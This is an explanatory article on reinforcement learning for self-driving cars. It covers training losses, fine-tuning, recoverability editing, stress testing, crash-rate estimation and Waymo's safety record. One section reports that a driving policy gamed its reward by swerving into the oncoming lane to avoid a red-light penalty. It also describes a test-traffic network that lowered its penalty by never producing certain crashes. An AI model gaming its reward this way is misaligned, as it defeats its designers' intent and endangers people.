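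$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\pi) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid o))\big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ for an observation o. Suppose the reference policy waits for a gap with probability 0.9 and squeezes through with probability 0.1. The divergence is about 1.76 if the new policy reverses these probabilities, but about 0.04 if it waits with probability 0.8. The program computes the penalty in the situations the new policy encounters, which go well beyond the recorded ones.

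Training used 20 billion simulated steps, or about 63 years of driving, and took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The researchers tested the policies among replayed human traffic in 10,000 new nine-second scenarios.

| Human driving data | Collisions at fault | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
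| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

Adding half an hour of human driving data cut the policy's at-fault collisions by two thirds, to 0.7% of nine-second scenarios. A leading imitation model trained on 52 days of data had a rate of 1.6%. But the policy also left the road more than twice as often as it did without human data, which offsets over half of the gain. Its collision rate still amounts to one at-fault collision every 21 minutes of driving, although the replayed drivers could do nothing to avoid a crash.

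### A red light that the policy drove around

A reward error lets a policy score well through behaviour that its designers did not want. Sisask and colleagues documented such an error at traffic lights. Their simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane that enters the junction, and penalizes any car that touches the line. The line does not extend across the oncoming lane, so the policy learned to avoid the penalty by moving into that lane and entering the junction on red.

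Sisask and colleagues examined 110 red-light violations in CARLA and attributed about 16% to this trick. The rest probably occurred because CARLA defines a violation more broadly than their own simulator, which counts only cars that touch the line while the light is red. CARLA also counts a car that crossed the line earlier but was not fully inside the junction when the light changed. Both definitions are reasonable, but a policy that satisfies the first can still repeatedly violate the second.

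A proposed additional penalty for driving through a junction on red would close this loophole. An action filter that used the same short line to detect cars running the light would also have missed the violation.

Other failures occurred because training included no reward for how the policy interacted with pedestrians, such as for letting one cross. The policy stopped in 39% of 64 scenes with a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk. When the pedestrian was already walking, it drove across in front of them in 15% of scenes, and it usually passed behind them rather than stopping.

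Some rules are hard to turn into a reward. Sisask and colleagues have found no general way for a program to determine whether a car gave way at a line, since a driver may yield by stopping, slowing down or arriving later. Human driving data could help, because a policy can learn from examples how to yield, without a formula.

### Fine-tuning a model that already drives

End-to-end models usually learn first from human driving. Vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and text and produce driving actions, also start from large collections of examples. Engineers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a narrower goal such as fewer collisions. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model generates actions or trajectories, a simulator or scoring program rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety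 in autonomous driving*, Guan and Li (2026) cite AutoVLA, a 2025 vision-language-action model, as an example.

Direct preference optimization uses pairs of outputs instead of a numerical reward. DriveDPO, also from 2025, applies it to end-to-end driving. For a better trajectory y⁺ and a worse one y⁻, the standard loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

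Here π₀ is the original model, π is the model in training, σ is the logistic function and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from the original. Suppose the original model slows down behind a parked van with probability 0.2 and passes close to it with probability 0.6. If training changes these probabilities to 0.4 and 0.3, the term in brackets equals log 4, and with β = 1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22.

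The comparison with π₀ discourages large changes, but the loss is computed only on the trajectories in the training pairs. The same network weights control the vehicle at roundabouts and traffic lights, so an adjustment made for parked vans can change its behaviour there. When a network becomes much worse at skills it learned earlier, researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Guan and Li used 1,708 nuPlan scenarios to measure how retraining a driving policy on its failures can damage its performance elsewhere. Their original policy collided or left the drivable area in 244 scenarios. They then adjusted all its weights with ordinary reinforcement learning, training only on scenarios it had failed. The new policy drove safely in 45.5% of the 244 scenarios but failed in 593 of the 1,464 that had previously been safe. Total failures therefore rose from 244 to about 726.

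This was a harsh form of fine-tuning. Engineers often mix in the original training data, adjust only a small part of the network or penalize departures from the original model, and any of these would probably have preserved more of the original model's skills. But the experiment shows why engineers must rerun the tests that the original policy passed after fine-tuning it. Results on the 244 original failures alone would have made the new policy look like an improvement.

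### Changing the policy only where it can recover

Guan and Li's method leaves the original network unchanged and adds a correction to its output in selected states. It groups states by what would happen if the original policy kept driving.

Suppose a car approaches a stopped truck and has no room to steer around it. The original policy holds the car's speed until the truck is 30 metres away and then brakes at 4 m/s², although the car could brake at 8 m/s².

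| Speed and distance | With the original policy | With the best correction | What the method does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 m/s, 50 m | Stops in time | Not needed | Leaves the policy alone |
| 18 m/s, 50 m | Hits the truck | Can return to safe control | Corrects the policy |
| 18 m/s, 15 m | Hits the truck | Still hits the truck | Has no recovery to offer |

When the car is 50 metres from the truck and travelling at 18 m/s, the original policy would begin braking at 30 metres but need about 40 metres to stop. If the correction makes the car brake at 8 m/s² immediately, its speed drops below 15.5 m/s in about a third of a second. The correction then ends because the original policy can stop the car before it reaches the truck.

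The states that the original policy handles safely form its feasible set. In theory, the program finds this set by starting with every state in which the car has not crashed or left the road. It removes any state from which the policy's next action leads outside the set, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove. The recoverable set contains states outside the feasible set from which some sequence of actions leads back into it without a crash.

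To find the fastest way back, the program computes a recovery value G for every state:

$$G(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the original policy is safe from } s \\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is already unsafe} \\ \beta \max_a G(f(s,a)) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The function f gives the next state, and β is a discount slightly below 1. If recovery takes four steps and β is 0.99, G is about 0.96. If no recovery is possible, G is 0. The edited policy is

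$$\pi_r(s) = \pi(s) + g(s)\,\delta(s)$$

where δ is the learned correction and the gate g is either 0 or 1. When g is 0, the vehicle does exactly what the original policy chose.

A real traffic scene has too many states for this calculation, so Guan and Li train neural networks to estimate feasibility, F, and recoverability, G. They label the training states for F by running the original policy and recording whether the run ends safely. They train the correction with PPO, using a reward of 1 for returning to the feasible set. On the road, the gate would open when F falls below 0.3 and G is at least 0.1, and close when F exceeds 0.9. The wide gap between the two F thresholds keeps the gate from rapidly opening and closing.

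In one test, the ego vehicle slowed for a red light while another car entered its path from the side. The original policy kept slowing and collided. The edited policy accelerated during three interventions, each lasting at most 0.9 seconds, and passed the other car with about half a metre to spare. When the researchers removed either of the first two interventions, the vehicle crashed. Because the method defines "unsafe" only as a collision or leaving the drivable area, its recovery reward does nothing to prevent the correction from running a red light.

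These are the results on the 1,708 scenarios:

| Policy | Earlier failures repaired | Safe scenarios made unsafe | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 244 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45.5% | 593 of 1,464 | about 726 |
| Recoverability policy editing | 48.0% | 13 of 1,464 | 140 |

Guan and Li report a 48% reduction in safety incidents, since the edited policy avoided 117 of the original 244 failures. It also caused 13 new failures, which makes the net reduction 43%. Ordinary reinforcement learning repaired nearly as many failures (111), so the method's main advantage is that it caused fewer new ones.

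The researchers prove that the edited policy keeps the vehicle safe after any recoverable disturbance. This guarantee assumes that the current state and action fully determine the next state, whereas a real pedestrian may stop or keep walking. It also assumes exact knowledge of the feasible and recoverable sets. It covers only disturbances that leave the vehicle in one of those sets, so it doesn't apply when another driver pulls out too late for the vehicle to recover.

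The 13 new failures are evidence that the trained networks do not fully meet the proof's assumptions. With exact sets, the gate would have stayed closed in scenarios that the original policy could finish safely. With the trained networks, it opened in 5.8% of them, or about 85 scenarios, and about one in seven of those unnecessary interventions probably led to a failure.

The method is also designed to return to the original policy as quickly as possible, which isn't always safest for everyone. In the truck example, it brakes as hard as possible even if another car is close behind. From some states, the vehicle can stay safe but can't get back to the original policy's feasible set, so it still needs a separate emergency manoeuvre.

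### What companies put around the learned policy

Rahmani and colleagues write that reinforcement learning is increasingly common in deployed autonomous vehicles. Waymo confirms that it uses reinforcement learning in simulation and that a separate onboard layer checks proposed trajectories. The policy its researchers described in 2022 had no such layer, so its failure rates do not apply to the company's taxis. The researchers left adding one as possible future work.

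PlusAI (2026), which develops software for driverless trucks, describes a similar division of work. It trains its SuperDrive system with self-play and real driving data. The planner proposes several trajectories, and a safety layer called Guardrails checks them for collisions and violations of other basic constraints before the truck follows one. The learned policy can propose some unsafe trajectories, as long as at least one candidate is safe and Guardrails identifies it.

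Tesla and Wayve describe their systems as end-to-end, which leaves open both the training signal and whether a separate program can overrule the network.

An outside assessor would need more than a company's statement that its vehicle uses reinforcement learning and a safety layer. The assessor would also need to know the terms of the reward, the share of trajectories the layer rejects, what the vehicle does when the layer rejects all of them, and where the layer gets its information. If the planner and the safety layer rely on the same list of detected objects, neither will account for a pedestrian missing from that list.

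## Searching for failures in simulation

Developers have no safety table for a whole city, so they have to find a policy's failures by testing. In simulation, they can run a dangerous left turn a million times without hurting anyone. The tests should show where the policy crashes and how often it would crash in real traffic. The accuracy of both results depends on how closely the simulator resembles the road.

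The work starts from the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a vehicle is meant to drive itself. For the left turn, the steps might look like this:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Define the operational design domain | T-intersections without signals, 50 km/h limit, daylight, dry or wet road |
| Derive scenarios | A car comes from the left while a pedestrian steps onto the exit crosswalk |
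| Choose pass criteria | No contact, nobody else forced to brake harder than 3 m/s², turn finished within 60 seconds |
| Search for failures | Vary speeds, gaps and sensor errors until the policy crashes |
| Estimate their frequency | Weight each crash by how often its circumstances arise in real traffic |
| Check the simulator | Compare simulated gaps, braking and detections with measurements at real junctions |

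Developers should set the pass criteria before they see any results. Otherwise, they may be tempted to relax a time or braking limit that the policy has just failed to meet.

### Scenarios and the coverage problem

In scenario-based testing, a scenario is a type of situation with a range for each of its parameters. For example, a car might approach from the left at 5 to 15 m/s, starting 20 to 80 metres away, and each choice of values gives one test case. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares such tests to a human driving test, because both check basic skills in situations the examiner knows in advance.

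The number of cases grows very fast as road users are added. If a car and a pedestrian have three parameters each, and each parameter can take ten values, there are a million cases. A second car and a second pedestrian raise that to a trillion. At one second per run, 1,000 processors would need about 32 years to run them all.

Testers therefore search for the critical cases instead of running every case. Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, took scenario types from a Chinese database of investigated crashes and used a search algorithm to choose test cases for Apollo, Baidu's driving system. The search found 84% of the safety-critical scenarios, considerably more than random testing did. But that percentage covers only the scenario types Zhou defined, so it doesn't account for kinds of crashes missing from the database.

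A search can also score high on coverage and still miss some outcomes. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, tested a controller that spins a reversing car through 180 degrees. They ran all 1,152 combinations of six parameters in the CARLA simulator, then checked how much a search with fewer runs would have found. The search starts with the extreme values, adds cases wherever neighbouring cases have different outcomes, and also samples the middle. It stopped after 631 runs. By then it had tried every value of every parameter, so its coverage was complete by that measure, but it had missed 14 of the 195 successful runs, including two small isolated groups. Success was the rarer outcome for this controller. With a policy that nearly always succeeds, a search of this kind could miss an isolated group of crashes.

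Even full coverage would not give a crash rate, because a policy that fails 1% of test cases might fail in situations that come up daily or once in a century. For this reason, Liu and colleagues argue that predetermined scenarios are insufficient. They cite a finding that over 90% of autonomous vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This is a good reason to test routine driving as well as unusual cases, but it doesn't show that routine driving is riskier per mile, since most miles are routine too.

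### A second learner that looks for crashes

Adaptive stress testing turns the search for failures into a reinforcement learning problem of its own. The driving policy stays fixed, and a second learner controls its surroundings, such as how pedestrians move and what errors the sensors make. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, a 2019 paper on the method, states the goal as

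$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_t} P(s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,a_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_t \in E$$

In this notation, a is an action by the surroundings, s is the state of the simulation, and E is the set of failures, such as all collisions. The learner searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure, and it does not need access to the policy's internals.

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph. The learner's reward was

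$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{after a collision} \\ -10{,}000 - 1{,}000\,d & \text{if time runs out with the pedestrian } d \text{ metres away} \\ -\log(1+M) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

M measures how far the pedestrian's acceleration and the sensor errors are from their averages, relative to their normal spread. Missing the pedestrian by 2 metres carries a penalty of 12,000. The penalty for a collision after 20 steps is about 36 if M is 5 at every step, but only about 8 if M is 0.5. The learner therefore reduces its penalty most by causing a collision, and reduces it further by keeping the acceleration and sensor errors close to average.

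The reward only approximates probability. Suppose one sequence has a single step with M = 10 and nine with M = 0, while another has ten steps with M = 1. The reward subtracts 2.4 for the first and 6.9 for the second, so training favors the sequence with the single extreme step. Under the normal distribution that Koren and colleagues assume for pedestrians, the ten mild steps are far more likely. Engineers should therefore treat such a search's ranking of failures by likelihood as rough.

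Koren and colleagues compared deep reinforcement learning with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences and explores the promising branches further. In all three of their scenarios, reinforcement learning found collisions that were more probable. They also report that it needed less than 1% as many simulator steps. Their figures support this for two scenarios, but in the third it needed 43% as many. For tree search, they multiplied the steps in an average run by 100 to allow for repeated runs. In the third scenario, a single tree search found a collision after about 18,500 steps, while reinforcement learning took 800,000 steps to settle on a solution.

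The same scenario produced the most useful crash, in which the pedestrian started further back and walked across. The car ignored anyone who had not yet stepped onto the road, so it reacted too late. The obvious fix is to make it respond to pedestrians at the kerb. In the other two scenarios, a pedestrian turned towards the car and walked into its path, so an engineer can learn little from those crashes about how to improve the policy.

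Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, changed the reward to deal with such cases. One version counts a collision only if the car broke the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for more than a set share of the run. The car was blameless in most of the collisions found with the original reward, but it had responded improperly in all of those found with the new one, usually for more than a quarter of the run. In one of these, sensor noise kept it from stopping at all for a pedestrian in front of it. However, the rules they used classify a response as improper only once a collision is imminent, so approaching a blocked crosswalk too fast would not count as improper.

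Another version of the search rewards collisions that differ from those already found. Without this reward, the search kept returning variations on a pedestrian who walks up to a car that has already stopped.

*Adaptive Stress Testing*, the 2018 paper that sets out the general framework, also describes a search for failures that occur in one system but not in another. Engineers could use this search to test a policy they have just retrained. For example, Guan and Li's edited policy caused 13 failures that the original had avoided, and engineers could use the method to search directly for more.

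Stress testing does not give a crash rate either. The most probable path to a crash might have a probability of one in a billion, while 1,000 variants of a different crash, each half as probable, would together be 500 times as probable.

### Estimating the rate of a rare crash

Suppose a policy crashes once in a million encounters. Estimating its crash probability p from n ordinary runs gives a relative error of about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of crashes. An error of 10% requires 100 crashes, or about 100 million runs.

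Importance sampling makes the dangerous events more frequent and then corrects for having done so. If P(x) is the probability of a run x in real traffic and q(x) is its probability in the altered simulator, each crash counts with a weight of

$$W(x) = \frac{P(x)}{q(x)}$$

and the estimated crash rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs. Suppose the altered simulator produces a crash in one run out of 100, each with a weight of 0.0001. About 10,000 runs then give 100 crashes, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0001 / 10,000, or one in a million. The precision is the same as before with a ten-thousandth of the runs.

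The weight of a run is the product of the factors from each of its steps. Suppose that at a given step, another driver might pull out in front of the ego vehicle with a probability of 0.0001 in real traffic and 0.1 in the simulator. The step contributes a factor of 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001, if the driver pulls out, and 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11, if the driver stays put. If the driver stays put for three steps and pulls out at the fourth, and the run then ends in a crash, its weight is 1.11³ × 0.001, or about 0.0014.

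Wrong weights give a wrong estimate that looks precise. If real drivers pull out three times as often as the traffic model assumes, every weight in the example should be three times as large, and the true crash rate is three in a million. The 10,000 runs still give an estimate of one in a million with a 10% sampling error, and more runs would reduce that error without correcting the estimate.

Even correct weights don't guarantee an accurate estimate. Suppose a second kind of crash also has a real probability of one in a million, but the altered simulator doesn't make it more frequent, so it has a weight of 1. There is a 99% chance that 10,000 runs contain no such crash, in which case the estimate is half the true total. If one turns up, it alone adds 100 in a million to the estimate. Over many repetitions the estimates average to the true total, but nearly every one is far off. If the altered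 simulator can't produce that crash, the estimate is too low even on average.

### Training traffic to be dangerous at the right moments

The hard part is deciding which events to make more frequent. Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a model to do this by controlling the surrounding cars (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, *Nature*, 2023). Because crashes are so rare, such a model receives almost no useful feedback at first. They therefore discarded the steps at which the other cars could not noticeably change the risk of a crash within about a second, and joined the remaining steps together.

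The first test of this method was the simpler task of causing as many crashes as possible. The method removed 99.3% of the steps from the training data, and the learner succeeded, while the same algorithm trained on all the data made no progress.

When used to estimate crash rates, the network controls only the probability that the most threatening car nearby makes a dangerous manoeuvre. All other behaviour follows a model of human driving. The reward penalizes crashes that have large weights, because they make the estimate erratic. But the network can also avoid the penalty by never producing those crashes. When Feng and colleagues let the network generate its own training data, tests in the resulting traffic underestimated the crash rate. They solved the problem by collecting the data with a fixed policy that made the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

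The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car, motorway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
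| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

In the 400-metre test, the trained traffic raised the crash rate by a factor of about 20,000, from 0.16 per million runs to 3.2 per thousand. The gain in efficiency was only a tenth of that because the weights varied. With equal weights, about 9,400 tests would have been enough. The test counts also leave out the computation needed to train the traffic, which Feng and colleagues did on 500 processor cores. But they reused the trained traffic for a second driving system without retraining, again with a speed-up of about 1,000 times.

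The last two rows come from a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The car drove on empty test tracks in Michigan among virtual cars that reacted to it. To reach the stated precision in 156 laps, it must have had a virtual crash in at least roughly one in six laps.

The track results are weaker evidence than the speed-up suggests. Feng and colleagues replaced their model of human driving with a simpler one for the track, because the full model would still have required around 10,000 laps. The larger speed-up was therefore achieved on an easier problem and cannot be compared with the simulated results. The car also received the virtual cars' positions by radio, so the experiment tested its planning and control but not its ability to detect objects. The tests varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, leaving out weather, temporary signs and roadworks.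 Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased because on average they match those from their own simulator of ordinary traffic, but this does not show that the simulator matches real traffic.

Liu and colleagues in the Michigan group have since proposed a framework for independent testing based on this method. A vehicle must first pass the predefined scenarios and then drive in trained traffic to measure its crash rate. The second test includes crashes between other road users, so if a policy brakes hard and causes a rear-end collision behind it, that collision counts against the policy. Neither test requires the manufacturer to reveal how its system works.

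### Training and testing against the same traffic

Bouton and colleagues trained and tested their left-turn policy in much the same traffic model, so the tests could not reveal errors in that model. If every driver in such a model brakes within a second when the ego vehicle pulls out, the policy learns to take gaps that are safe only when drivers brake that quickly. On a street where one driver in 500 is looking at a phone, the ego vehicle crashes about once in every 500 turns into such gaps.

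A better search method cannot find failures that the simulator's traffic model cannot produce. A stress tester cannot make a driver ignore the ego vehicle if the simulator doesn't include that behaviour, and importance sampling gives zero weight to any event that has zero probability under the traffic model. Self-play has the same weakness. The policies trained by Sisask and colleagues often gave way on the main road but never crashed into each other, so a test in which all the other vehicles were copies of them would not have revealed this habit as a fault.

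Testing can also be circular when it measures danger in much the same way as training. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (Liu, 2026) defines a risk field around the ego vehicle from the distance and relative speed of obstacles, the position in the lane, the road's edge and comfort. The field penalizes the policy during training, and closely related measures decide which scenarios enter the test library. This saves effort, but a danger that the field omits gets little attention in training or testing. The field has no term for road friction, for instance, so a stopped car 20 metres ahead gets the same risk value on a wet road as on a dry one. The framework does include slippery roads, but only because a person added them as a scenario type.

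Once developers train a policy on the failures they find, those cases can no longer serve as an independent test. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, add every failure to the training set, retrain, and then test on newly drawn scenarios. When a policy passes, they can state with a chosen confidence that its failure probability is below a chosen limit. They did this for a pole balanced on a cart and for a small drone. The limit applies only to the distribution the scenarios were drawn from, so for a car it would be no better than the traffic model. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that an unsafe policy will pass. If an unsafe policy has a 5% chance of passing one test, the chance that at least one of ten such policies passes is about 40%.

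A better safeguard is to make the test independent of training by varying what training held constant and using pass criteria that were not in the reward. Chandra Shekar and colleagues did both when they tested the stunt controller. Its developers had worked on dry asphalt from a single starting state, and reported that 90.11% of attempts ended within 10 degrees of a half turn. Chandra Shekar and colleagues varied the weather, how long the car stood still beforehand, and the speed and angle at which the controller moved to its next phase. To pass, the car had to complete the turn and have almost stopped spinning and sliding when the controller handed back control. Of 1,152 runs, 215 completed the turn and 195 (16.9%) met both criteria.

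That drop overstates how badly the controller handles new conditions, because the speed and angle thresholds are the controller's own settings. Six of the twelve combinations of thresholds never worked. The best one succeeded in 54 of 96 runs. Of those 96, 24 began half a second after the simulator placed the car on the road, when it was probably still settling on its suspension. No run with that start succeeded at any setting, so the best combination succeeded in three quarters of the other 72. The sample also contains only 192 physically distinct cases, because lighting and the length of the recording made no difference, as intended.

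The effect of the pass criterion is more convincing. The test software's own score accepted a wider range of angles and kept measuring after the controller had finished. The best setting by that score had a success rate of 54.2%, but it had no successes under the stricter criteria, because the car reached the half turn only by coasting after the controller had finished.

For the left turn, engineers could reserve whole types of danger for testing and leave them out of training, as when testing uncertainty estimates. They could also count a run as a failure if another driver has to brake hard, provided the reward did not already penalize this.

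### How realistic are the simulated road users?

Popular simulators such as SUMO and CARLA usually move other vehicles by simple rules or by replaying recordings, according to Rahmani and colleagues. Both methods have flaws. Replayed drivers can't react to the ego vehicle, and Feng and colleagues found that SUMO's standard rule-based drivers are designed never to crash. They replaced these drivers with a model, based on recordings of human driving in Michigan, that gives the probability of each manoeuvre a driver might make next.

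The simplest check on such a model is to compare its predictions with what recorded drivers did. A closed-loop check lets the simulated drivers keep driving and compares their speeds, gaps and near misses with real ones. This is more demanding because small errors can build up. If a simulated driver has a 1% chance of doing something impossible every tenth of a second, about 63% of ten-second runs will contain at least one such error.

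Crash rates provide a further check. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports 2.93 crashes per million miles in simulated traffic at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records for 2016 to 2021. The agreement is impressive, since ordinary simulators may produce no crashes at all. But the totals could still match if the simulation had too many rear-end collisions and too few crashes at junctions. The comparison also covers only people driving among other people, and drivers may treat a car with nobody at the wheel differently.

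A recording can't show how a driver would have responded if the ego vehicle had acted differently. For example, a driver who sped past a waiting car might have braked if that car had pulled out. Rahmani and colleagues list this among the requirements that earlier surveys of traffic simulation neglected. Some of the missing evidence can come from staged encounters on a test track and from records of how people react to driverless cars already on the road.

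Crashes are too rare in ordinary recordings for a model to learn much about them. *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines ordinary driving data with data from real crashes. Its model represents normal and risky behaviour separately, so that a simulated driver, cyclist or pedestrian can shift smoothly from one to the other. The researchers report that it produces more varied scenarios than earlier methods. Variety helps to find failures, but estimating a crash rate also requires knowing how often people shift from normal to risky behaviour.

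Learned world models replace the simulator's rules with a network that predicts how the whole scene will develop, sometimes including what the cameras would record. Rahmani and colleagues write that such models are now widely used in simulation. They can reproduce details that nobody would write by hand. They also make the circularity harder to notice, because a policy trained inside a world model may learn to exploit the model's mistakes, and a test inside the same model will repeat them. A generated scene that looks convincing is poor evidence that the model is accurate enough for testing. It is more useful to check that the policy brakes at the same moment in the generated scene as in the real one.

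The same applies to simulated sensors. Engineers can run the vehicle's detection software on a real recording and on a simulated copy of the scene, then compare which road users the software misses and for how long. Duration matters because real misses, unlike those in the left-turn simulator, are probably not independent. Feng and colleagues drew virtual cars into the test car's camera images and could add rain, snow or fog, but the car made its decisions using positions it received by radio.

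A simulator may also be accurate in one respect and wrong in another. Chandra Shekar and colleagues performed two of the stunt turns with a real Mini Cooper. It turned through 179.3 and 170.7 degrees, close to the simulated average of 181.6. Peak sideways acceleration, however, averaged 17 m/s² in successful simulated runs, compared with 1.6 and 4.9 m/s² in the real car, which drove more slowly. The simulated body leaned by only a quarter of a degree, while the real one leaned by two degrees or more. Harder cornering should make a car lean further, so the simulated suspension was probably too stiff. Two runs are very few, but they suggest that engineers can use this simulator to predict where the car will point but should not rely on it to determine whether the car would skid or roll over. Emergency braking on a wet road depends on the same tyre forces, so engineers would have to check it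 on a real road surface.

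## Judging safety from miles driven and crashes recorded

Evidence from real roads avoids the main weakness of simulated tests, their dependence on a traffic model. But serious crashes are so rare that a fleet can drive for years without showing how safe it is. A longer record without crashes is stronger evidence of safety, and the strength of that evidence is calculated the same way for simulated turns and real miles.

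### What a record without crashes proves

Suppose a policy has the same probability p of crashing in every run, and no run affects another. The probability of n runs without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

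The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For the left-turn policy of Bouton and colleagues, it gives the figures mentioned earlier. After 10,000 runs without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as 0.0003, and it would take about 30,000 such runs to support the required rate of 0.0001. If one run ended in a collision, the total needed would rise to about 47,000.

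A policy that meets the requirement can easily fail this test. If its true crash rate is 0.00005 per run, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a crash. To have a 90% chance, it would need a true rate of about one crash in 285,000 runs. Engineers should therefore plan for more runs than the minimum and decide in advance how many crashes they will accept.

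### From simulated turns to road deaths

A simulator can produce 30,000 turns quickly, but fatal crashes are too rare for a fleet to record many in a short time. In a 2016 report for RAND, an American research institute, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. They used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, quotes their estimate that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

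The calculation assumes that every mile is equally risky and that the cars don't change. It also compares the cars with a national average that includes motorways and country roads. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

Showing that a system is safer than human drivers takes even more miles. RAND estimated that it would take 5 billion miles to show a 20% lower death rate, according to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020). Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and the safer system about 44. Chance alone makes a count of 44 vary by about 7 either way, so a gap of 11 is only just large enough to detect. *Automated Driving System Safety* criticizes RAND and others for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The inaccuracy matters little with 44 deaths, but it is serious with two or three.

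Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. For injuries, that is enough to support firm conclusions.

### The newest crash records

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, but not the miles those vehicles drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, so researchers can calculate a crash rate for Waymo but not for its competitors.

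The main outside study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. The preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. It excludes motorways, where the driverless cars did not yet operate.

Most of the work went into making the two sets of crashes comparable. Hughes (2026) points out in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through. Until June 2025, companies had to report any physical contact, even a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers generally have to report only injuries and damage above a set amount, often $1,000, and they don't report everything they should.

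Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 reports from all companies to 977 separate incidents, then to 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They read the account of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, of which 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver.

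Those cars had travelled about 50 million miles, which gives 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The table also shows Waymo's own figures for all its driverless miles up to June 2026. The intervals in the last three rows are approximate, based on Waymo's rounded counts and on the assumption that the human rates are exact.

| Source and type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
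|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS: reportable to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
| IIHS: injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68–89%) |
| Waymo: any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Waymo: airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Waymo: serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |

A common objection is that 50 million miles are too few to compare with the 222 billion that people drove in the same places. But the precision depends almost entirely on the smaller group's crash count. For 64 crashes, the limits of the interval are roughly the measured ratio, 0.32, multiplied and divided by

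$$e^{1.96/\sqrt{64}} \approx 1.28$$

which gives 0.25 to 0.40. More human miles would barely change this, because the human drivers already had about 900,000 crashes.

Small counts do make the results for single cities and crash types uncertain. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure rests on two crashes. The crash types show the same problem:

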